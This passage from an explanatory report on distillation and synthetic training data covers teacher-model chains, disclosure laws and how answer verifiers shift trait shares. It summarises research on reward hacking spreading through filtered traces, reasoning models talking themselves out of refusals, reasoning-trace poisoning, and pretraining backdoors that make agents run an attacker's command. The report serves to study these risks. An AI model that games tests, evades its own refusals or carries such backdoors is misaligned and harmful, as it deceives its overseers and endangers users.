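The American government joined the accusers on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale distillation" by Chinese companies. By then Anthropic said seven Chinese laboratories were involved. China called the claims unfounded (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning dated back to July and involved more than 15,000 users, with a core group linked to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Anonymous sources have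 separately claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their newest models largely on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

No outsider has confirmed that a particular Chinese model was trained on a particular set of outputs from Claude or OpenAI's models. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and cites evidence that includes network addresses, payment methods and request metadata, but it has not published the logs. It also has an interest in the outcome, since in the same statement it presents the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips. The evidence it describes would also be better for identifying who sent the prompts than for showing what they did with the answers.

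The practice extends beyond Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a *South China Morning Post* report that the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The article also describes a trade in logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. A developer that buys these logs doesn't choose the prompts or settings, and may not know for certain which model produced the answers.

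### Teachers inside the company

A developer that uses its own model as the teacher avoids most of these problems. It can keep the weights unchanged, read the raw reasoning and store complete logs, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. According to Anthropic, frontier laboratories "routinely distill their own models" into smaller and cheaper versions for customers.

Outsiders can at least test an external teacher that the developer names, whereas an internal teacher may be a checkpoint that nobody outside the company will ever use. For example, the checkpoint that wrote the 600,000 reasoning samples for DeepSeek-AI's R1 came from before the last round of reinforcement learning, which is when the company's report says it trained the model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Microsoft's specialist copies, which taught MAI-Thinking-1, also differ from any model on sale.

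Developers can have practical reasons to prefer a checkpoint without safety training. It won't refuse to write about a chemistry problem that sounds dangerous. Refusals can interfere with making data, as when the Llama model refused to rewrite unsafe passages for Tan and colleagues. But a checkpoint without safety training may also have tendencies that later training would have removed. The choice of checkpoint determines which tendencies could be passed on to a student, and the next two sections examine whether mathematics problems can transmit them.

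External teachers can lack safety training too. Nvidia's card lists a dataset of 327 million tokens, based on two collections about morals and social norms, and names Mixtral-8x22B-v0.1 as the model that generated it. This is a base model from the French company Mistral, which released the instruction-tuned version separately. The card gives the instruction-tuned version's full name elsewhere, so the entry may well be exact. If so, the dataset was generated by a model with no training in how to respond to people. Unlike with an internal checkpoint, anyone can download this model and inspect its output.

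### Teachers that had teachers

The teacher named for a dataset was often itself trained on another model's output. Nvidia's training data for Nemotron 3 Nano includes its own Nemotron-PrismMath, a 4.6-billion-token dataset for which it lists three generating models. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI trained mostly on samples from the unreleased R1 checkpoint. Nemotron 3 Nano therefore learned indirectly from a checkpoint that Nvidia did not choose and that nobody outside DeepSeek-AI can examine.

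PrismMath also drew on OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset whose solutions DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Ettinger and colleagues used the same dataset as one of the three parts of Olmo 3's General Reasoning Mix. Two American developers that publish their sources in unusual detail therefore depend on the same Chinese teacher model through one or two intermediate datasets, and readers can learn this only by looking up where those datasets came from.

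A chain of teachers can also include a model whose own training is disputed. Nvidia lists Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking among the generators of its post-training data. If Anthropic's allegations are right and Moonshot used Claude's outputs for that model, some of Claude's habits could have reached Nemotron without Nvidia being able to know. There is no evidence that this happened, but a developer that documents only its immediate teacher can't rule it out.

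It is hard to predict what happens to a trait over several rounds of distillation. Each student copies its teacher imperfectly, each filter removes something, and other data dilutes the rest. These should all weaken a trait that has nothing to do with the task. But if several students share a habit and later serve as teachers, a new student can pick it up from all of them at once. Wang reports that people who build these models believe students of already distilled models are more likely to fall into repetitive loops, but supports this with only a few single training runs.

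A model can also influence the data without writing any of it. For pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic with a small classifier, then decided how much of each topic to include. The classifier had learned from a Llama model's labels and more than 500,000 labels from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The pages are ordinary web text and would show no sign of these models' influence.

### Who holds these roles at frontier laboratories

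Ai2's list of contributors shows who worked on the data, though not who made each decision. Even a list of who worked on the data is hard to find for the largest commercial laboratories. The OpenAI job description that reportedly introduced the term "mid-training" suggests that the company had people assigned to this stage by 2024, but it doesn't show who picks the teacher's checkpoint, who may change the acceptance rule, or whether a second person has to approve either choice.

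No public document appears to answer these questions for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Each company may have strict controls, with a log of every checkpoint and a reviewer for every script, or may let a single engineer start a generation job with whatever checkpoint is convenient. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because both would produce the same finished model and the same published benchmark scores.

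For some Chinese laboratories, the only information about who chose the teacher comes from the distillation disputes, not from the companies themselves. Anthropic claims to have traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to have matched metadata from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. If this is accurate, Moonshot's external teacher was not chosen by a junior employee acting alone.

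### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act is one of two laws that require some disclosure about synthetic training data. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where providers report whether they created such data or had someone create it, and which general-purpose models on the market generated it. For models that are not on the market, including their own, providers give more general information.

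California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources, the kinds of data and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data to build the system, but explaining its purpose is optional.

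For Olmo 3's program-verifiable dataset, a summary on the European template would name GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while under the Californian law a developer could state only that it had used synthetic data. Neither law would require the developer to disclose the dated version of either model, the prompts or the number of attempts per problem. In California, the developer might mention the Python programs that checked the answers in a remark about filtering, but it wouldn't have to describe how they worked or what they failed to check.

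Both laws are weakest where developers have the most discretion. An unreleased checkpoint has no public name that readers would recognize, so even an honest entry in the European summary reveals little about it. Chains of teachers are another gap. The template's question covers data that the provider created or commissioned. A provider could instead list a public collection of traces by title among its public datasets, without mentioning the model that generated them.

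This is partly because legislators wrote the laws to tell copyright holders and consumers what kinds of material went into a model. Neither group has much use for the temperature setting of a generation job, though someone investigating an inherited trait does.

### How much one person could change

In Olmo 3, one Qwen model used two prompts to rewrite 10 billion tokens of Python code, a tenth of the mid-training mix. A sentence added to either prompt would have applied to every file, while changing the same amount of text by hand would require editing more than 11 million documents. This is the main reason a person who writes the generation script is in a different position from one who contributes examples.

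The acceptance rule has a less obvious influence, because it can change a dataset without changing any text. Suppose a teacher produces eight correct traces for each problem, 10 percent of correct traces have some harmless-looking habit, and the developer keeps one trace per problem. If the developer chooses at random, 10 percent of the dataset will have the habit. If the rule prefers traces with the habit whenever there is one, the share rises to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. Every trace in the dataset is still a correct output from the documented teacher. Someone would need the rejected traces to detect the shift, and developers have little reason to store them.

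Either case can happen without bad intentions. A rule that selects shorter or tidier traces also selects for any traits that tend to accompany shortness and tidiness, and the person who wrote the rule may never learn what those traits are. If an engineer types the wrong checkpoint name, the log entry is the same as if they had chosen that checkpoint on purpose.

Several things limit what one person can achieve. Other datasets dilute the altered one, and a tenth of the mix is an unusually large share, since most of Olmo 3's trace sets make up less than 2 percent each. A change that damages the data will probably lower the dataset's scores in the trial runs and keep it out of the mix. Colleagues may also read the script. Later, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning may each weaken the effect, although SFT on traces from the same teacher may strengthen it, as the previous section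 explained.

These limits work best against changes that are large, crude or harmful to performance. A reviewer reading a script can catch an odd sentence in a prompt, but has to know how two models differ to see that replacing one checkpoint name with the other matters. The trial runs help only if the change affects a benchmark. Open publication lets thousands of people search Ai2's data and prompts, but only after the model has been trained, and other developers may not publish theirs. At a company that doesn't, perhaps only the few people with access to the logs and a reason to read them could notice a change in the teacher or the verifier.

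## What an answer check lets through

Unlike the acceptance rule in the last example, most verifiers don't directly select for a habit. But they can still change how common a habit is in the data, and the size of the change depends on a single ratio.

### How filtering changes a trait's share

Suppose that some of a teacher's traces show a trait, T, and that the verifier accepts some of the traces, A. Answer-only filtering doesn't edit any text. It only discards traces, so the ones that remain follow the teacher's own distribution, conditioned on acceptance. Bayes' rule then gives the trait's share of the kept traces:

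P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T) / P(A)

The same rule gives the share of traces without the trait. Dividing one by the other removes P(A) and leaves the odds, meaning the number of traces with the trait for each trace without it:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × P(A | T) / P(A | no T)

If the verifier accepts traces with and without the trait at the same rate, the last ratio is 1 and the share of traces with the trait stays the same. This is true whether the verifier accepts 1% of traces or 99%.

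If 5 percent of a million traces have the trait and a verifier accepts 60 percent of the others, 570,000 traces without the trait remain. The table shows what happens to the 50,000 traces that have it.

| Acceptance rate for traces with the trait | Number kept | Share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30,000 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 4.2% |
| 95% | 47,500 | 7.7% |
| 1.1% | about 570 | 0.1% |

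The 60 percent row is for a trait unrelated to solving the problem, such as a favourite phrase or the nationalistic remarks that Nvidia found in some teachers' output. Nvidia needed a separate keyword filter for the remarks, and the formula shows why an answer check could not have replaced it.

The 50 percent row could describe line 9 of the egg trace, which advises against checking. A teacher with that habit probably makes more mistakes, so the verifier removes some of its traces, but the share of traces with the habit falls by less than one percentage point. The trait in the 95 percent row is something like gaming the tests, and filtering makes it more common.

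The last row shows that an answer check would nearly eliminate the trait only if traces with the trait failed about 99 percent of the time, and few habits damage a teacher's mathematics that much.

In this example, filtering can multiply the trait's odds by at most 1.67, because the other traces already pass 60 percent of the time and no acceptance rate can exceed 100 percent. The increase can be much larger on hard problems. If honest attempts at a problem pass 2 percent of the time and attempts that game the tests pass 95 percent of the time, filtering raises the share of traces that game the tests from 5 percent to 71 percent. Cheating is therefore most common in the data for problems that the teacher can't solve honestly.

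The effect also compounds if the student later becomes a teacher. If the filter accepts 95 percent of traces with the trait and 60 percent of those without it, three rounds of generating and filtering would raise the trait's share of the traces from 5 percent to about 17 percent. This assumes that each student reproduces the share in its data exactly, which real students won't do.

The formula uses acceptance rather than correctness, so it already includes the verifier's errors. A developer who keeps the rejected traces can estimate the ratio for any trait visible in the text by counting. Finding out which accepted answers are cheats is harder. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that this can't be determined from a record of prompts, responses and verifier labels, even one that includes the model's parameters and gradients, without information about correctness from another source. The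 argument concerns reinforcement learning, but a filtered dataset has the same problem because its labels come from the same kind of verifier.

### Uneven problems and long traces

The calculation treats all the traces as one pool, but the teacher answers many problems of different difficulty. A trait's share of the pool can therefore change even if the trait never affects whether a trace passes.

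Suppose that half of the million traces are for easy problems, where the verifier accepts 90 percent, and half are for hard ones, where it accepts 30 percent. The teacher expresses some trait, such as apologising, in 2 percent of the easy traces and 8 percent of the hard ones, so the overall share is again 5 percent. Of the traces with the trait, the filter keeps 9,000 easy ones and 12,000 hard ones, which together make up 3.5 percent of the 600,000 accepted traces. If the 2 and 8 percent were swapped, the share would rise to 6.5 percent.

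Overall, the verifier accepted 42 percent of the apologetic traces and 61 percent of the others. The rates differ because the teacher apologises more on problems it tends to get wrong, not because apologising leads to mistakes. Keeping the same number of accepted traces for every problem would bring the share of apologetic traces back to 5 percent, provided that every problem had enough accepted traces.

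Longer traces also have more influence on training, because the loss sums over tokens. If traces with a trait make up 5 percent of the documents and are twice as long as the others, they contain 9.5 percent of the tokens. Dropping traces that break off at the token limit counteracts this by removing some of the longest ones.

Even the share of tokens is a poor guide to what a student will learn. A 20-token remark makes up only 0.2 percent of a 10,000-token trace, but the loss is larger on tokens the student doesn't expect. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a trait the student picks up, because the formula only gives how much of it the student will see.

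### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one such experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with one incorrect test case. A program could pass every test only by treating the incorrect case as a special exception, which the researchers counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and 28 percent of its answers were hacks.

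The researchers then built a dataset with no hacks. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and had a language model look for remaining hacks. They also inspected the results by hand and found two or three hacks that the model had missed. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before, even though none of the programs it trained on contained a hack. Hacking went down when the system prompt stayed in the training examples.

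The likely cause is the reasoning above the programs. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the traces mention the test cases, 32 percent state an intention to pass them, and 20 percent point out that a test is wrong. In one example, the trace discusses returning the first of three numbers to satisfy a faulty test, but the program below it correctly returns the largest. A filter that checks only the program accepts this example, so the student trains on the reasoning too.

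The researchers also tested whether the data carried a hidden signal that only a closely related model could pick up, by training other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the system prompt left in, so a hidden signal can't be the whole explanation.

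The result for the two GPT-4.1 models suggests that a trait's share in the data matters mainly relative to how often the student already shows that trait. Training on honest programs with suspicious reasoning can make a fairly honest model less honest and a dishonest one more honest.

This was a small fine-tuning run on one kind of task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They agreed with commenters that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. If hacking still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the main cause.

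Parts of the setup resemble ordinary practice, though. Developers often give a teacher a system prompt that doesn't appear in the finished training data. Their filters are usually weaker than this one, which looked specifically for hacks. A filter that ran all the tests on each program would have rejected the honest programs, because they fail the faulty test, and kept the hacks.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence from a more realistic setting. In work on production training pipelines, removing the episodes of reward hacking didn't remove the misaligned behaviour that followed from them.

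### Goblins

A trait can also spread through model-written data when a reward slightly favours it, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and GPT-5.4 used them even more.

OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. This is equivalent to a selection ratio above 1, although nobody intended to select for goblins.

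The reward applied only when the personality was switched on. But as mentions increased with it on, they increased by nearly the same proportion with it off. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model produced more of these words, some of its outputs became data for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them made the habit stronger. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

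OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

The account doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of the reward, so it isn't clear how much of the habit came from imitation. It also doesn't cover mid-training, and the reward measured style, not correct answers. But it shows that an unintended trait persisted across several versions of a widely used product, even though the company had full access to its data and training records.

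It also shows the limits of searching for a known trait. The words were easy to find once OpenAI knew to look for them, but the first investigation included them only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked. OpenAI says no sudden change in an evaluation or training measure had pointed to the problem. A habit that is harder to search for by keyword, such as flattering the user or avoiding a subject, could have lasted longer.

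### Refusals after training on mathematics

Developers care about safety, but verifiers for mathematics and code don't measure it. The OpenThoughts students became much more willing to comply with harmful requests. They may have copied something from their teachers, or training on data without refusals may have weakened what they had learned before.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) mostly supports the latter. It describes reasoning models that, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, talk themselves out of refusing without any trick by the user. The paper attributes this to a general increase in compliance, combined with the model's ability to make a request seem less harmful as it reasons. If so, the problem can arise even when every trace is sound, and no filter on the traces would solve it. Adding a small amount of reasoning about safety to the training did solve most of it, with little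 loss in the model's other reasoning.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied refusals in four open reasoning models. In distilled models, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. These patterns carried over between models distilled from the same teacher, so distilled models appear to learn some of their refusal behavior from how the teacher starts its traces. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't affect this unless the opening influences the answer.

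These explanations are compatible, and a fairly simple experiment could separate them. Researchers could train copies of one student on the same problems, giving each copy correct traces from a different teacher, and compare how often the copies refuse. A drop in refusals in every copy would come from training on this kind of data, and differences between copies would come from the teachers.

A developer could also try to remove the risky reasoning directly, but this can discard most of the data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined traces that a teacher had written in response to harmful requests and identified five risky patterns, including reasoning that never recognises the request as harmful and reasoning that supplies dangerous details before the final refusal. Removing every trace with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6 percent of the data.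 Such patterns are bound to be more common in these safety traces than in algebra, but filtering still works poorly when a trait appears in most of a teacher's output, so it is better to change what the teacher writes.

Developers are also unlikely to notice such a change by testing the student on more mathematics. Askin and colleagues point out that prompts differ in how much room they leave for a coherent but harmful response. An open question about a risky investment leaves a lot, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves very little. After harmful fine-tuning, the models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, gave more misaligned responses to prompts that left more room.

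All of these studies concern models after fine-tuning. Mid-training usually comes before a model's main safety training, so there may be fewer refusals to weaken, and later training could restore them. But the model could still open its traces the way its teacher did when that training begins.

### Reasoning altered on purpose

An attacker can get past a check on answers by altering only the reasoning. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a dataset of reasoning traces for others to train on. The attacker alters the reasoning in about 1 percent of the examples and leaves every question and final answer correct. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim will train, or with what settings. The aim is to change the trained model's responses on a subject that doesn't appear in the dataset.

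The researchers' aims included promoting a product, teaching a false belief about a scientific or technical concept, and making generated code depend on an untrustworthy package. They report success rates above 70 percent on the targeted subjects. In some experiments, the altered examples were about chemistry and the targeted questions were about online privacy.

Scores on three reasoning benchmarks also rose by 10 to 15 percent, presumably because nearly all of the dataset is sound reasoning. Developers who screen data with trial runs would see only the improvement, so they would favour the dataset.

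Altered traces with correct answers always pass a perfect verifier. If they make up 1 percent of a pool and 60 percent of the other traces pass, filtering raises their share to nearly 1.7 percent. A second answer check would change nothing in a public dataset from which the wrong answers have already been removed.

Chaudhari and colleagues list three popular datasets, OpenThoughts-114K, OpenR1-Math-220k and OpenMathReasoning, among the possible targets. Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes text from all three. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with them, but developers of base models download the same public collections as everyone else.

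These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most used a dataset of 1,000 examples, so 1 percent is about ten traces, which the student was trained on several times. In mid-training, the same ten traces would be among millions of documents, and much more training would follow. The altered reasoning is also obvious to anyone who reads it. Automatic checks detected some of it, but only by discarding many sound traces too.

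#### When the answer resists

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had much less success in a related study, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. They also left the questions and answers in their altered examples unchanged. They wanted the student to drift from one mathematical problem to another in its reasoning and then give the answer to the wrong problem. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to frozen weights.

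Forty altered examples had no effect. With 280, the student's reasoning drifted in 64 percent of the tests, but its final answer drifted too in only 14 percent. The model often corrected itself while reasoning or returned to its usual logic when it reached the marker that begins the answer. Foerster and colleagues see this as a form of robustness that reasoning models have developed without being trained for it.

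The results may differ from those of *Thought-Transfer* because the attacks target different kinds of output. A mathematical problem has one right answer, which the model may be able to reach regardless of the reasoning it has just written, whereas a recommendation has no single right answer. If so, altered reasoning is a poor way to make a model bad at mathematics, which benchmarks would reveal, but a better way to change its opinions and preferences, which they would miss. The two studies differ in too many other ways, including model size and the kind of fine-tuning, to settle this.

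The low figure for answers is only partly reassuring, because when the student later becomes a teacher, the next student will train on its reasoning.

### How many documents are enough

The calculations so far have used shares, but for one kind of attack the number of documents matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The attacker can add a fixed number of documents to the training data. In the main experiment, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish.

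Researchers pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The larger models saw far more clean text, about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data instead, the largest model would require over 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest, so this finding makes large models look considerably easier to attack.

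Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) later qualified this, finding that the minimum number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning appears to depend on batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. With batches of 128 and 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. When there were 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. When there were 1,500, the effect stayed strong with up to 400,000 clean examples.

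A higher proportion of poisoned data doesn't always have a stronger effect, either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the rate of German responses rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction increased in a dataset of fixed size. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never responded in German after training on 15,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Mixing in clean data, which should protect a student from a teacher's habits, can evidently sometimes make the student more likely to pick them up.

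*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage that gibberish and language-switching text do in pretraining, and finds that sensitivity also depends on model size and changes over the course of training. The figure of 250 therefore describes particular behaviours in particular training runs and can't be assumed to apply to every trait.

#### After the rest of training

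Souly and colleagues didn't go on to train their pretrained models to be assistants. In a smaller experiment, they continued pretraining on clean data, and a backdoor slowly weakened at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor attack across most of the training pipeline. Their attacker can place documents on the public web but cannot access the developer's systems, and wants the finished agent to run the attacker's command on a user's machine when a trigger appears. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

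In the strongest setting, poison made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens. The finished 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. With a different kind of trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format. It emerged with supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then weakened it only slightly, if at all. The poisoned model scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tasks.

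But 0.1 percent of this training set is about half a million documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the weaker attack worked on only 1.4 percent of the prompts, in a single training run. The number of documents needed evidently rises with the difficulty of the behaviour and with how much clean training follows, so the near-constant count for gibberish can't be used to estimate the number for other behaviours.

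It also isn't clear whether larger models retain more. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger with model size. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which used poisoned data to make models prefer one named entity over another, found that larger models lost more of the preference in fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. This may be because ordinary training examples can bring up a general preference and correct it, whereas clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger. Most traits that a teacher might pass on by accident are more like the preference than the backdoor.

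None of these experiments poisoned a mid-training mix, and Hu and colleagues list the effect of doing so as unknown. Poisoning might work better there than in pretraining, because less clean training follows, giving a planted behaviour less time to fade, and because each document is a larger part of the mix. But the learning rate is falling, and an outsider can't get data into a curated mix just by putting up a web page. The attacker would need to alter a dataset that the developer chooses, or work for the developer.

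In the worked example, even a check strict enough to cut a trait from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would leave about 570 traces that show it. That is discouraging for the defender, because it is more than twice the number of documents that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. However, learning a habit from mathematical traces is a different task, and nobody has measured how many examples a student model needs.

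## Traits carried without visible signs in the text

Most of the traits described so far leave signs in the traces that a reader could find, such as a stated intention to pass a faulty test or a mention of goblins. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that appears unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Other groups have since repeated it, disputed it and proposed several explanations.

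### The basic experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers give a language model a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only replies that contain nothing but numbers and separators, collect 10,000 of them, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these examples. This student model never receives the system prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

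The trait can be more harmful than a preference for cats, and the data can be closer to what developers use in mid-training. According to Askin and colleagues, students in Cloud's experiments also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or chains of thought from a misaligned teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) passed on animal preferences through solutions to GSM8K problems and colour preferences through Python code.

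Paraphrased text can also pass a teacher model's preference to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase other text without changing the meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. This finding is relevant to the parts of Olmo 3's mix that a second model rewrote, such as the OpenMathReasoning solutions and the Python files.

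A student can acquire a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong measured how much training raised the student's log-probability for each of 30 possible answers. A teacher told its favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's log-probability for "green" more than for "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A developer who tests a student only for its teacher's exact preference could therefore miss the transfer.

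Students sometimes pick up the topic of a teacher's preference but not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that loved something with teachers that hated it. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 42 percent of their answers, compared with 39 percent for students of a cat-hating teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson. Students of a crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite in 65 percent of their answers, compared with 3 percent for students of a crimson-hating teacher.

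### Why a shared base matters

According to Anthropic's summary of the original work, teachers did not reliably pass on their preferences to students with a different base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared base matters. A simplified version can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

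Let f(θ) be the outputs of a model with weights θ on some set of inputs. Teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and the teacher then acquires its trait through a small change d. For a small enough change,

f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jd

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared error:

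L(θ) = ½ |f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)|²

At θ₀ the gradient of this loss is approximately −JᵀJd. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student in the opposite direction, by

Δ = η JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the change has any effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs, the student moves at least partly towards it. If the teacher's change d came from one small training step on questions about cats, then, to a first approximation, the student's step on number sequences also lowers its loss on the cat questions or leaves it the same.

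The guarantee is fairly weak. In a model with two weights, let J = (1, 2) and let the teacher's step be d = (0.3, −0.1), so that Jd = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The student then moves by η × (0.1, 0.2). Its first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's and its second in the opposite direction, so the student has not copied the teacher, even though the inner product of their steps is positive, at 0.01η.

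Even this weak guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights. Most of its training closes the gap between its base model and the teacher's, which are unrelated. If the student's Jacobian is K, the part of its step that comes from the teacher's change d is ηKᵀJd. The inner product of that part with d is η(Kd)·(Jd), which can be positive or negative. If the two models have different architectures, d isn't a possible change to the student's weights. Transfer between unrelated models is still possible, but the mathematical reason to expect it no longer applies.

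#### What the argument leaves out

Training on reasoning traces violates several of the argument's assumptions. The student trains on one sampled token at each position, not the teacher's full set of probabilities. Averaged over many samples, the next-token loss still pulls the student towards those probabilities, but sampling adds noise that can hide a weak signal.

An answer filter also means that the student imitates only the teacher outputs that the verifier accepted. This moves the student towards correct answers even if the teacher is an unmodified copy of the base, and this extra movement can be towards d or away from it. The teacher's change may also be large, especially if the teacher has been through a full course of reinforcement learning.

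The argument also covers only the first step. The student is then no longer at θ₀, and the next step may not help. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over about 300 steps in a small network that classifies handwritten MNIST digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

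The student then classified 55.3 percent of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, when guessing would give about 10 percent. Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two gradients agreed in direction on 78 percent of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 perpendicular ones.

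They then repeated the training and subtracted from each update whatever part would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this network, tiny improvements repeated over a few hundred updates were enough to transfer the skill, and removing them stopped the transfer. However, the student matched the teacher's outputs directly, without sampling or filtering, and Kitkana and Arora warn that the result may not hold where the first-order approximation breaks down.

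### What carries the signal

The algebra explains why a student might move towards its teacher, but not which numbers in its training data make it prefer a particular animal. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, meaning that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. In their example, increasing a model's probability of writing "owl" also increases its probability of writing "087", and a prompt containing "087" can lead the model to prefer owls. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that prefers owls would then learn to produce "087" more often, and "owl" along with it.

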